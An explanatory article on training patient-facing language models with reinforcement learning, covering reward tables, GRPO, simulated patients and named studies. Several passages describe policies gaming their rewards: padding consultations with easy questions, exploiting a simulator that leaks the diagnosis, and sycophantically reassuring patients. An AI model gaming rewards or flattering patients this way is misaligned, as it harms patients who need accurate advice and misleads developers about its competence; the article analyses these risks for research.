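# Reinforcement learning for language models that talk with patients: rewards, simulated patients and safety risks

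## How a language model is trained by talking with patients

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a rule gives the result a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring actions more likely. Since about 2025, several research groups have used this method to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to interview, advise or comfort patients. The model holds thousands of practice conversations, usually with another program playing the patient, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind of conversation that scored highest.

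Many people already ask chatbots about their health. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) puts the number at more than 300 million a week, by the company's own count. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% of whom use chatbots for health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor, and both uses are effectively medical consultations. OpenAI mentions "dedicated training" for health conversations but does not name the method, so outsiders cannot tell how much it resembles published reinforcement learning methods.

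### A consultation and an exam question

The writer of a medical exam question knows the answer and includes the findings that point to it. For example, a candidate might read about a 46-year-old woman with vomiting, a stiff neck and a headache that reached full strength within seconds, and have to decide what should happen next. If the same woman wrote to a language model, she might say only that she has had an awful headache since yesterday and would like to know what she can take. She leaves out the stiff neck and the sudden onset because she doesn't know they matter. They are red flags, facts that signal possible danger and call for urgent action, and the model will get them only by asking. At some point it must also stop asking and give advice, such as taking a painkiller and resting, making an appointment or calling an ambulance.

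In an Oxford University study with 1,300 participants, described in AP's *What to know before asking an AI chatbot for health advice*, chatbots given complete written scenarios named the underlying condition 95% of the time. Yet people who used chatbots to research hypothetical conditions made no better decisions than people who relied on web searches or their own judgement. Participants often left out information that the chatbot needed, and they had trouble telling the good advice in a reply from the bad. The researchers ran the study in 2024 on models that are now old, so the gap between how chatbots perform on written scenarios and how well they help people may have changed. But the conversations went wrong even though the chatbots had the medical knowledge, so more medical knowledge would not necessarily solve the problem.

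Clinicians have a related weakness called premature closure, in which they settle on a diagnosis before gathering the findings needed to support it. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper on training a model through whole consultations, describes premature closure as the most common source of diagnostic error in clinical practice and equally prevalent in AI systems. The paper also reports how long consultations are, which indicates how much room they leave for this error. Text consultations with an earlier Google system averaged about 21 turns, and real clinical visits run to about 150 spoken utterances.

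### The consultation as a decision process

Researchers model this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical framework for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The *hidden state* is everything true of the patient that she has not yet said, such as whether her headache comes from muscle tension or from bleeding around the brain, how it began, and whether she takes blood thinners. An *observation* is whatever she types. An *action* is either another question from the model or a final decision that ends the conversation. The *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a rule that maps the conversation so far to the next action. An *episode* is one complete conversation, from her first message to the final decision or the turn limit. The *reward* is the number assigned to an episode or to a step in it.

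Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, use about the simplest reward that still captures the problem:

R = U[μ][a] − c · n

Here μ is the hidden state, a is the final decision, and the table U gives the value of each decision in each state. The policy receives a penalty c for each question it asks, and n is the number of questions. Murphy and Saenz set c at 0.03. If the decision has a value of 0.90 and the policy asked three questions, the reward for the episode is 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81. Another question raises the expected reward only if it is expected to improve the decision's value by more than 0.03.

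Some invented numbers for the headache example illustrate this. Assume that one patient in ten has the bleed, which is far more than in reality. Advice to rest at home scores 1 if the headache is harmless and 0 if it is a bleed. Emergency care scores 1 for a bleed and 0.5 for a harmless headache, because it wastes the patient's night and frightens her. A policy that never asks questions does best by sending everyone home, which averages 0.90. Asking one question that perfectly separates the two conditions raises the average to 0.97, which is a perfect score of 1 minus a 0.03 penalty for the question. Asking therefore scores only 0.07 higher, even though the policy that never asks misses every bleed.

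If only two patients in a hundred have a bleed, sending everyone home averages 0.98 and the careful policy still averages 0.97, so the best policy under this reward never asks. The learning has worked correctly, but the table penalizes the fatal mistake too lightly. If that mistake scores −10 instead of 0, sending everyone home drops to 0.78 and the question is worth asking again. Whoever fills in the table therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, how many questions the model learns to ask about a headache. Murphy and Saenz present their own tables as choices of experimental design and do not claim that they estimate real outcomes.

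### Imitation, preference and checkable rewards

Reinforcement learning usually comes after other kinds of training, such as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to imitate the clinician's side of example conversations. Developers collect these conversations and adjust the model so that each next word the clinician says becomes more probable. SFT works well for teaching tone, format and standard protocols.

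In preference learning, a person or another language model reads two replies and picks the better one. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions then serve as the reward. Preference learning may be necessary for some of what matters in medicine. Murphy and Saenz concede that a fixed rule cannot capture every clinically important property, and say that communication, the expression of uncertainty and shared decisions, for example, may need human judgement. They also warn that when a language model is the judge, its own preferences and biases can pass into the model being trained.

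Checkable rewards, called "verifiable" in the literature, come from a test instead of the judge. In mathematics, a program compares the answer with a known solution, and in programming it runs the code. In a simulated clinic, it can compare the final decision with the case record. The score is exact, but it measures only what the test covers.

Imitation has trouble teaching a model when to stop asking questions. Take a transcript in which a good doctor asks the headache patient four questions and then advises rest. The model learns that advice tends to follow an exchange like this one. The transcript doesn't show what a fifth question would have revealed, or what happens to a patient for whom stopping at four would be a disaster. Comparing single replies has a similar defect. A rater choosing between one more question and a piece of advice cannot know which would have ended better, because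 the rest of the conversation never took place. Liévin and colleagues formally describe ordinary RLHF as the decision process reduced to a single step, in which the prompt is the state, the reply is the action and the reward is immediate. They conclude that turn-by-turn supervision, from demonstrations or from preferences, "cannot teach" a model when to move on from taking a history.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can teach a model when to stop asking questions, because example conversations contain stopping points that the model can copy. This sometimes works well. One of Murphy and Saenz's supervised models already gathered information carefully, and further reinforcement learning made it worse on high-risk patients. But as they note, SFT does not directly optimize the trade-off between asking for more evidence and committing to a decision. It reproduces whatever trade-off the examples contain,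 and the model has little to copy when a conversation is unlike any of them.

### GRPO with four conversations

Most of the recent clinical systems that use reinforcement learning rely on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical problems. The model works through the same case several times, and GRPO reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average.

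If the case is the woman with the bleed, every conversation opens with the same message from her about an awful headache. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, the conversations soon diverge. Murphy and Saenz run eight conversations per case, but four are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Episode | What the policy did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Asked how the pain began and whether her neck was stiff, then sent her to emergency care | 0.8 | +1.26 |
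| B | Made the same decision after a string of needless questions | 0.6 | +0.63 |
| C | Told her to see a doctor within the week | 0.2 | −0.63 |
| D | Recommended a painkiller after one question | 0.0 | −1.26 |

The mean of the four rewards is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.0) / 4 = 0.4. The episodes differ from it by +0.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.4. Square those differences, average them and take the root, and the result is the standard deviation, about 0.32. Each episode's *advantage* is its difference from the mean divided by that standard deviation:

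advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The algorithm then makes every word the policy wrote in episode A somewhat more probable in its context. It does the same for the words in B, about half as strongly, and makes the words in C and D less probable in the same proportions. A built-in limit keeps any one update from changing the policy much. The updated policy then moves on to the next case, and the process repeats for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

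The algorithm trains the policy only on the words the policy generated. The patient's replies stay in the transcript as input, but Murphy and Saenz use a mask to exclude the simulator's text from the update. Without the mask, training would also teach the model to produce patients' lines, including those of patients who happened to lead to high scores.

An episode's advantage depends on how its score compares with the others in its group. Episode B's advantage was +0.63 here, but if the other three episodes had all scored 0.8, it would have been −1.73, and training would have discouraged the same conversation. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the absolute size of the gap between scores. Suppose all four episodes reach the right decision, but three score 0.81 and the fourth scores 0.78 because it asked one more question. The fourth episode's advantage is again −1.73. Once a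 policy gets a type of case right every time, the penalty for asking questions may be the only remaining source of differences in score, and training then pushes the policy towards asking less as strongly as it would if the differences were large.

When every episode in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This is harmless if all the episodes succeeded, but if they all failed, the model doesn't learn to handle the case, and the cases it always fails may well be the rare and dangerous ones. Murphy and Saenz therefore test before training whether a model can produce at least one good conversation in twelve tries. If it can't, they recommend training it on more supervised examples first.

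### Why the patients are simulated

GRPO's requirements are almost enough on their own to rule out training with real patients. At eight conversations per case, one pass through 300 cases, the number Murphy and Saenz use for each task, takes 2,400 conversations. The same patient must start the conversation afresh each time, with no memory of earlier attempts. GRPO also needs some conversations to go badly so that it can compare them with better ones. The model learns to copy episode A by comparison with episode D, in which a woman with bleeding in her brain gets a painkiller, and no hospital could allow that to happen just to train a model.

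Old transcripts don't solve the problem either, because they include only a patient's answers to the questions her own doctor asked. If the policy asks something else, the transcript contains no answer. So developers use a simulated patient, usually a language model instructed to play the part, which answers from a case record that the policy can't see. The case record also gives the correct decision, which may not be known until weeks after a real consultation, if ever.

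A policy trained on simulated patients learns what works in the simulation, which may not work with real patients. Murphy and Saenz generate their patients with a deterministic program, not a language model. These patients answer every question truthfully, and every finding is either present or absent, so a policy can become very good at interviewing only patients who give clear answers. The simulator leaves out ambiguous symptoms and conflicting records, and Murphy and Saenz say that their results support no conclusion about clinical efficacy.

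### Paying for the decision or for the steps

Each conversation in the table above received a single number at the end, called an outcome reward, which depends on the final decision and the total cost. This reward states the goal well but gives the policy very little information about which steps helped. In episode A, the question about how the pain began may have settled the decision while the one about her neck added nothing, yet both receive the same +1.26, as does a polite opening line. With enough episodes, the useful question should appear more often in high-scoring conversations, which is how the method eventually separates the two. Meanwhile, the policy may settle on a simpler pattern that scores well enough, such as committing after one question to a middling option that suits most patients.

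A process reward is given for a step within the conversation. Murphy and Saenz compute one from entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Their simulator contains the frequency of each finding in each condition, which it uses to calculate the probability of each hidden state after every answer. The reward for a question is the entropy before the answer minus the entropy after it, and a repeated question gets no reward.

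For the headache, a 10% chance of a bleed is 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If the patient says the pain came on over an afternoon, the chance falls to 2% and the uncertainty to 0.14 bits, so the question's reward is 0.33. If she says it came on within seconds, the chance rises to 50% and the uncertainty to 1 bit, so the formula gives the consultation's best question a reward of −0.53. If she then reports a stiff neck and the chance rises to 95%, the uncertainty drops to 0.29 bits, and the second question's reward of 0.71 more than offsets the first question's negative reward.

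The two credits add up to 0.18, which is the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the end. This always holds, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. Murphy and Saenz add the credits into one total for the whole dialogue, so their process reward amounts to a bonus for ending the conversation with little doubt about the patient's condition. That is sensible to reward, but it is less of a step-by-step signal than its name suggests. The policy commits too early if the bonus is too small and keeps questioning the patient for too long if it is too large.

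### What a reward can pay for, and what happens when it is wrong

Developers can reward a model for asking useful questions or reaching the right decision. They can also base the reward on a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a model judge (a language model in place of a human rater) applies to the conversation. Other options are to base it on what the patient understands or feels by the end, or on the patient's approval.

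Each of these rewards is an imperfect measure of good care, and a policy in training learns to exploit the cases where a high score doesn't require good care. Reward over-optimization means training so hard on an imperfect measure that the score rises while what it was meant to measure stalls or worsens. If a rubric gives a point for asking about medication, the easiest way to earn it is to ask every patient the same question, whatever they came for. If patients score the conversation by how reassured they feel, a patient with a headache will give a higher score to a policy that tells her it's probably nothing. The second case is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

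The standard early study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Measuring the effect against human judgement would have taken an enormous number of ratings, so they used one large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings and then optimized a language model against those smaller models. The language model's scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, but its score from the large one rose for a while and then fell.

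A policy can exploit a reward even when the reward relies on exact checks. Murphy and Saenz used a reward with no judge and still found policies whose average score rose as they handled emergencies worse. They argue that a policy able to exploit an exact rule may also exploit a learned reward model. Gao and his colleagues could tell when training began to make the model worse only because they kept a second measure that wasn't used in training. Murphy and Saenz similarly switch off the bonus for reducing uncertainty before they test a policy. They also report results for high-risk patients separately, because two or three failures among sixty cases hardly change the average.

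## How simulated patients are built

Developers build a simulated patient from a hidden case record, a persona, rules on what the patient volunteers and limits on reply length. Some systems also check each reply before passing it to the policy. A policy can exploit the simulated patient as well as the reward. The patient's answers determine which questions are worth asking, so the policy can learn to use any pattern in those answers, whether or not it occurs in real patients' answers.

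### What the record leaves out

No case record covers everything a policy might ask about. If the policy asks the woman with the headache whether she takes blood thinners and her record doesn't mention medication, the simulator needs a rule for what she answers.

*Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (Liao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) generally has the simulated patient deny anything the record doesn't mention. The policy would then treat information missing from the record as a negative finding.

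*ProMed* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which rewards a model for asking useful questions, has the simulated patient say "I don't know" when the record doesn't contain the answer. This avoids a false denial, but it is unrealistic when the question is about something like the patient's own tablets. Over many episodes, the model can also learn which topics the records usually cover and stop asking about the others.

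*PatientSim* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) lets the simulated patient make up an answer that fits the rest of her profile. This keeps the conversation natural, but a developer who trains a policy with such a patient still calculates the reward from the original record. If the patient says she takes a blood thinner that isn't in her record, and the recorded diagnosis is a tension headache, training can penalize the policy for taking her answer seriously.

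### One record, three patients

A persona describes how the patient behaves and what she understands and remembers. *DischargeBench* (2026), which simulates patients receiving instructions as they leave hospital, sets education and health literacy separately. Education shapes the patient's vocabulary, while health literacy determines how well she interprets medical information and puts a care plan into practice. Another setting controls her memory, including whether she fills gaps with approximations or says she isn't sure.

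The replies below are invented. In all three cases, the policy has asked the headache patient whether the pain came on suddenly or built up. According to her record, it reached full strength within seconds, her neck is stiff and she has vomited twice.

| Patient | Reply | What the policy still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | "Suddenly. It was at its worst within seconds. My neck's been stiff since then and I've been sick twice." | Very little |
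| Terse | "Suddenly." | The stiff neck and the vomiting |
| Symptom-minimizing | "Quite quickly, I suppose, but it's only a headache. I'm sure it'll pass." | How quickly, and everything else |

All three replies are consistent with the record, but they create different training problems. With Murphy and Saenz's penalty of 0.03 per question, the total penalty for taking a history is 0.03 with the cooperative patient and at least 0.09 with the terse one. A policy that meets only cooperative patients can also learn to treat an unmentioned symptom as absent, which works well in its simulation but fails with the other two women.

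### The state-aware patient simulator

In the simulator that Liao and colleagues built to test language models, a prompted language model called the state tracker classifies each message before the simulator replies. The categories are inquiry, advice, a request for a physical action, an unrelated topic and the end of the consultation. The tracker also labels each inquiry or piece of advice as specific or vague. If it is specific, the tracker searches the record and copies out any passage that answers it. Together with the opening greeting, these distinctions give ten types of message, each with its own rule for the reply.

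A separate step then writes the reply from the conversation so far, the rule and the copied passage. It doesn't receive the rest of the record, so when the record doesn't answer a question, this step has no new facts to leak.

Liao and colleagues noticed that models got more information out of the simulated patient by repeatedly asking vague questions, so they made the patient respond to such questions by asking for a more specific one. Without this rule, a policy trained with reinforcement learning would probably have learned to ask vague questions quickly, because doing so would have worked in every episode. But the tracker's instructions classify "Where do you feel uncomfortable?" as vague, although a real patient would simply answer it. Doctors often begin with open questions like this, and a policy trained on this simulated patient would learn to avoid them.

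To test the simulator, Liao and colleagues took 50 hospital cases and had GPT-4 write both sides of ten-round conversations. Human reviewers corrected the answers and the message types, which produced 4,000 test questions. On these questions, the simulator behaved more like people playing the patient than other simulators did. Its scores also varied less during a conversation than the human players' scores, which is convenient for a test but makes the simulator less like people.

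### PatientSim's emergency patients

PatientSim builds its patients from records of real emergency visits to a Boston hospital, taken from the de-identified MIMIC databases. A language model extracts symptoms, history and habits from the notes, and a second prompt filters out profiles that fit their diagnosis poorly. Where the notes omit details such as occupation or exercise, the model invents plausible ones. The 170 resulting profiles have 24 items each and cover heart attack, pneumonia, urinary tract infection, intestinal obstruction and stroke.

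*VeriSim* (2026), which presents a competing simulator, objects that MIMIC consists mainly of intensive-care patients, many of them unable to talk. This objection largely does not apply to PatientSim, because Kyung and colleagues selected emergency visits and excluded records that mentioned coma, stupor or altered mental status. Of their patients, 56% had walked in.

The selection causes other problems for training on these patients. The hospital admitted 164 of the 170, so training would include almost no patients who should be sent home. Kyung and colleagues also removed records that mentioned slurred speech or aphasia (loss of language), because these could be confused with poor English. The 29 stroke patients therefore lack one of the best-known warning signs of stroke, and a policy would learn that asking about speech doesn't help.

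Each profile receives one of 37 personas, which vary in personality, level of English, memory and confusion. Thirty-six of them combine six personalities (neutral, distrustful, impatient, overanxious, overly positive and verbose) with three levels of English and two levels of memory. The other is a highly confused patient, who at first gives unrelated answers and becomes clearer over several turns if the doctor is reassuring. A policy in training could learn to reassure every such patient, even one with good reason to be afraid, because reassurance brings clear answers.

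The prompt also limits most patients to three sentences per reply and verbose ones to eight, caps each sentence at 20 words and tells the patient to reveal details gradually. Llama 3.3 70B, which Kyung and colleagues chose to play the patient, doesn't always follow these instructions. Patients with advanced English averaged 27 words per sentence when another language model played the doctor, and 19 with human clinicians, who asked shorter questions. If longer questions lead to longer answers, a policy trained with these patients can learn to ask them.

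For the factual test, a model judge compared the simulated patient's sentences with the profile. About 98% of the sentences that related to a profile item agreed with it, but about 39% of the sentences that conveyed information included something the profile didn't contain. Clinicians rated these sentences 3.91 out of 4 for plausibility. Kyung and colleagues ran this test only on neutral, clear-headed patients with good memories, so it doesn't address another objection in *VeriSim*, that a patient told to forget may invent a timeline that contradicts the record.

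Four clinicians also held 108 conversations with simulated patients of all kinds and rated the simulator 3.89 out of 4 on average across six criteria. After each conversation, they listed their three most likely diagnoses. The model doctor, GPT-4o mini, listed five. The table shows how often the lists included the correct diagnosis.

| Patient's personality | Model doctor, five guesses | Clinicians, three guesses |
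|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 71% | 83% |
| Distrustful | 65% | 71% |
| Impatient | 59% | 76% |
| Overanxious | 94% | 88% |
| Overly positive | 38% | 69% |
| Verbose | 59% | 71% |

Each personality had only about 18 conversations, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The result for overly positive patients is harder to dismiss, because the model missed most of their diagnoses despite having more guesses than the clinicians. Its success with overanxious patients is less impressive because nearly all the patients were ill enough to be admitted to hospital, so the anxious ones had good reason to worry. A policy trained on these patients could learn to treat anxiety as evidence of serious disease, and it would then overreact to healthy people who worry.

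### Checking a reply before the policy sees it

Ding and colleagues compared three versions of a patient, all simulated with the same language model, Qwen3-32B. The plain version answers from a list of facts. The second adds a fact checker, which rejects any reply that is irrelevant or unsupported by the list, identifies the problem and has the model try again. The persona version gives the patient a random Myers-Briggs personality type, which changes the tone, wordiness and certainty of the answers but still ties them to the list.

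Ding and colleagues had a separate model score 500 exchanges with each version of the simulated patient for relevance and factuality. They also tested a policy they had already trained on questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and measured its accuracy when it had to get the missing facts from each version.

| Version | Relevant replies | Factual replies | Policy's accuracy on MedQA |
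|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.6% | 92.4% | 56.2% |
| With fact checker | 94.4% | 97.2% | 59.1% |
| With persona | 95.2% | 94.4% | 58.2% |

The checker cut unsupported replies from 38 in 500 (7.6%) to 14 (2.8%). The other differences in relevance and factuality are small enough to be due to chance. ProMed's policies ask about four questions per case, so errors can add up over a conversation. If the errors are independent, 27% of four-question conversations with the plain patient contain at least one unsupported answer, compared with 11% when the checker is on.

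Ding and colleagues show that a policy trained on a patient who answers from a list of facts also copes with other patients who do so. They conclude that their method doesn't depend on a particular simulator design during training, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because they trained the policy with one patient model and changed the patient only for the test.

*A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) describes a simulator that numbers every fact in the record, translates the relevant ones into everyday language and marks where each appears in the reply. "Individual psychotherapy," for example, becomes "talked to someone." Developers can use the marks to trace each phrase back to the record, but the simulator removes them before the system under test sees the reply.

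### How developers measure fidelity

Agreement with the record is the easiest property to measure, but a simulated patient that says almost nothing will score well on it. Kyung and colleagues therefore also measured coverage, the share of the profile's categories that came up in conversation, which was 73% for their chosen model. Coverage also depends on the doctor's questions, so a low score isn't necessarily caused by the simulated patient.

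Liao and colleagues measured accuracy by how many words of the correct passage reappear in the reply. This favours simulated patients that recite their records over those that describe the same symptom in their own words. Three of their other measures rely on keywords. A reply counts as an honest denial if it contains a word from a list of negatives, so "no, it's much worse than that" could be counted as one.

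A different problem with relevance scores is that they can penalize realistic replies, because real patients don't always answer the question. If the policy asks about a stiff neck and the simulated patient asks whether she is going to die, a strict checker would reject the reply and make the simulator try again. The policy would then get no practice with frightened patients.

Clinicians can notice things that no automatic score covers. In the PatientSim study, however, they read the persona description before judging how well the simulator played it, so their ratings show that the simulated patient matched the description and their own expectations. In *SimAI* (2026), participants write the profile themselves, for a mental-health condition they know or have experienced. This helps them notice errors, although they are still comparing the simulator with the patient they had in mind.

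*PatientHub* (2026), a framework that brings many simulators together, says model judges with rubrics have become the practical way to measure realism because experts' time is expensive. In the PatientSim study, chance-corrected agreement between the judge and the clinicians was only 0.32 (1 is perfect) on exact realism scores, but rose to 0.88 when near misses counted as partial agreement. Such a judge can probably identify a bad simulator but is less reliable for choosing between two good ones.

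Developers can test a simulated patient's language more directly by comparing it with transcripts of real consultations. They can compare how much information patients volunteer, how often they hedge and what words they use for pain. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) criticizes earlier simulators for relying mostly on dialogues written by language models. However, most real transcripts record people talking to doctors, and the same people may write differently to a chatbot.

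### What a policy learns from a flawed patient

A sample conversation from Liao and colleagues shows an overly cooperative patient. The patient has a lump on the ear that has bled repeatedly for three months, and the record above the conversation lists a lymph node containing tumour tissue. The model playing the doctor attributes the lump to chronic inflammation and suggests antibiotics. The patient promises to take them exactly as directed, keep the ear dry, get enough rest and eat a balanced diet. Training on patients like this gives a policy no incentive to check whether people understand its advice, can afford it or intend to follow it.

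Simulated patients can also give too much information. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) reports that PatientSim's replies often contain enough detail for a diagnosis. The paper's version makes patients vaguer about where a symptom is, what it feels like, when it began, how long it lasts and what makes it better or worse. Clinicians found the vaguer patients more realistic. A policy trained only on the more detailed patients could learn to stop asking after two or three questions.

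The patient with the lump is also too articulate, describing a scan with the phrase "cartilaginous segment of the external auditory canal." If simulated patients talk like radiology reports, the policy can learn to ask technical questions and rely on matching phrases in the answers. It would get no practice recognizing that "my ear's all blocked up" might describe the same problem. PatientSim's language levels and the lay translations in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* are attempts to correct this.

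A leaked diagnosis does more direct damage. PatientSim's prompt includes the diagnosis, to help the model judge how ill the patient should seem, and forbids the patient to reveal it. In thousands of training conversations, a few simulated patients may break that rule, and GRPO reinforces whatever question led them to do so. The policy can then learn to get the answer by asking "What did the last doctor think it was?", which would be a sensible question in a clinic. Liao and colleagues found that the patient information in their hospital cases stated the diagnosis outright. The safest solution is to withhold the diagnosis from the simulated patient as well as from the policy, as Ding and colleagues did in an experiment on hospital records.

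The doctor and patient can also swap roles. Both are usually language models tuned to be helpful, so the simulated patient may start proposing diagnoses or recommending tests. The policy being trained as the doctor could then learn to make encouraging remarks while the patient does the reasoning, and still be rewarded for a correct decision. A fact checker that only looks for contradictions might miss this, because sensible medical advice doesn't contradict the patient's record. PatientSim prompts the model to set aside any awareness of being an AI, which may help it stay in role but doesn't guarantee that it will.

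### Varied and hostile patients

The usual reply to these criticisms is to train on a wider range of patients. A shortcut that works on a cooperative patient may fail on a distrustful one, so it would earn less reward on average and training would reinforce it less. The PatientSim results partly support this, since training could address the model doctor's failures with overly positive patients. *MoBayes* (2026) tests a diagnostic system against overanxious, distrustful, dazed and verbose patients, and ResidencyRL includes adversarial patients in training.

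Adding more personalities doesn't fix a flaw that every persona shares, such as denying symptoms that the record doesn't mention or occasionally revealing the diagnosis. Language models also portray some difficult patients poorly, so a patient meant to be hostile may be fairly polite. Kyung and colleagues report that most of the eight models they tried had trouble portraying impatience and distrust, and suggest that safety training may be the cause.

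The mix of simulated patients also affects what the policy learns. If half the patients in training hide serious symptoms, the policy can learn to disbelieve people who say they feel fine and send too many healthy people to hospital. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* addresses part of this problem by choosing medical profiles based on data about how real patients responded to antidepressants. Developers need similar data to decide how often each personality type should appear, because giving every type equal weight is a guess.

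Most personas also stay the same however the policy behaves. *EmoPatient* (2026), a simulator for practising palliative care conversations, notes that changing emotion is still peripheral in most patient simulators. Real patients may open up after a kind answer or stop talking after a careless one. If a simulated patient stays equally distrustful throughout, the policy has no incentive to earn her trust.

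## Rewarding useful questions

The simplest way to reward a policy for asking questions is to give it a fixed reward for each question the patient answers. More elaborate rewards depend on how much an answer reveals, or how much it helps the policy reach the right decision. All of these rewards are based on the assumption that more information about the patient leads to better advice. It often does, but a question can reduce uncertainty without helping the patient.

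### A point for every answer

*Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DoctorAgent-RL, a system that rewards useful questions by a fixed amount. Its 8,086 training cases and 2,082 test cases cover eight categories of disease. They come from real Chinese-language conversations between patients and doctors, which a language model translated into English. The policy and the simulated patient both start as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model. The policy first goes through SFT on 1,000 conversations, then trains with GRPO on a reward with three parts.

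| Part of the reward | Points |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Up to 5 for the diagnosis and up to 5 for the recommended treatment |
| Information | +1 for each question the patient answers, −2 for each question she refuses |
| Compliance | −2 for a question in the wrong format, −5 for giving no diagnosis within the turn limit |

The total reward is the unweighted sum of the points. If the headache patient answers four questions and refuses to answer one, and the policy receives 2.5 points for its diagnosis and 5 for its recommendation, the total is 4 − 2 + 2.5 + 5 = 9.5.

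Feng and colleagues calculate the accuracy points with a fixed rule so that the policy has no judge to exploit. The rule is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the policy's words that appear in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that the policy used). It is exact but crude, because it only compares words. If the record says "subarachnoid haemorrhage", a bleed around the brain, the wrong answer "subarachnoid cyst" earns 2.5 points for getting one of two words right, while the correct answer "bleeding around the brain" earns nothing.

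DoctorAgent-RL's information points encourage unnecessary questions. Five easy questions earn as many points as a perfect diagnosis, whatever the answers reveal. A policy that can identify the problem after three questions can still earn points by asking about sleep, appetite and exercise. Murphy and Saenz's penalty of 0.03 per question would discourage this, but DoctorAgent-RL does not penalize a needless question that the patient answers.

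Several rules limit the padding. Each training episode allows a random number of turns, from 2 to 10, and the policy's input includes how many remain. Running out of turns without a diagnosis carries a 5-point penalty, which cancels the reward from five answers. Each refusal carries a 2-point penalty, which discourages careless questions. If the patient answers a question with probability p, its average reward is p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, which is positive only when p is above two-thirds.

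As a side effect, that last limit favours questions that are sure to get an answer. Asking how long the headache has lasted reliably earns a point, but asking about blood thinners could lose two points if the record doesn't mention medication and the simulated patient doesn't guess.

Feng and colleagues found that larger turn budgets raised the system's score quickly at first and then slowly, as patients ran out of useful things to say. In training, however, the ninth answer earns the same point as the first. DoctorAgent-RL uses relatively many turns, and Feng and colleagues argue that all of them are valuable because the system outscored its competitors. But that score shows only that the conversations worked as a whole. The comparison with a version trained by SFT alone is better evidence against padding. That version used even more turns and scored 6.5% lower, so reinforcement learning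 did more than teach the model to keep talking. The experiments don't include a version without the information points, so they don't show whether those points helped.

The full system averaged 53.9 out of 100 for diagnosis and recommendation, as scored by a larger Qwen model. Human evaluators also compared the systems on 100 test cases, without knowing which model had produced each conversation. They rated DoctorAgent-RL highest for diagnosis, question quality and coverage of the relevant information, with GPT-4o the closest competitor.

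Feng and colleagues then tried the system on 20 real patients, aged from their 20s to their 80s, who consulted it online about their own conditions. Its diagnosis exactly matched the reference for 14 of them (70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%). Feng and colleagues describe no comparison group, so the test can't show whether the untrained model, or a doctor using the same chat window, would have done better. They claim that the result bridges the gap between simulation and reality, but also call for larger trials. The test shows that the policy can hold a useful conversation with real people. It is weak evidence about rare dangerous mistakes, because a system that harms one patient in ten would have about a 12% chance of harming none of 20 patients.

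### Measuring what an answer reveals

A fixed payment treats a decisive answer and a trivial one alike. Information gain, which Murphy and Saenz also reward, separates them by measuring how far an answer reduces entropy. For a set of possible diagnoses with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit, the unit in the earlier headache example, is 0.69 nats.

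Suppose the headache patient has either migraine or a tension headache, with equal probability. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5), or 0.69 nats. She then says that light hurts her eyes, which raises the probability of migraine to 0.9. The entropy falls to −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.33 nats, so the answer's information gain is about 0.37 nats.

A developer can score a question before the patient answers by averaging the gain over the possible answers. If she is equally likely to say that light doesn't bother her, and this would make a tension headache 90% likely, the expected gain is also 0.37. A single answer can increase uncertainty, as the sudden onset did earlier, but if the probabilities are consistent, uncertainty can't increase on average across all possible answers.

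Verma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a training method called information gain fine-tuning (IGFT) in *Aligning Medical Conversational AI through Online Reinforcement Learning with Information-Theoretic Rewards*. The model interviews a patient, played by GPT-4o-mini, for ten turns and then writes a history of present illness, the part of a medical note that describes how the current problem developed. The researchers trained two base models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on 350 case descriptions that doctors wrote for Avey, a maker of symptom-checking software.

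IGFT measures entropy over the facts recorded in a case, not over possible diagnoses. A case has 10 to 15 facts on average, and each one that hasn't come up yet counts as one bit of uncertainty because the method gives it a 50% chance of being mentioned. For every question, the method uses similarity of meaning, matching keywords and a relevance score from GPT-4o-mini to estimate the probability that the answer will reveal each fact. The gain for a fact is one bit minus the entropy at this new probability.

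| Chance that the question reveals the fact | Remaining entropy (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.71 |

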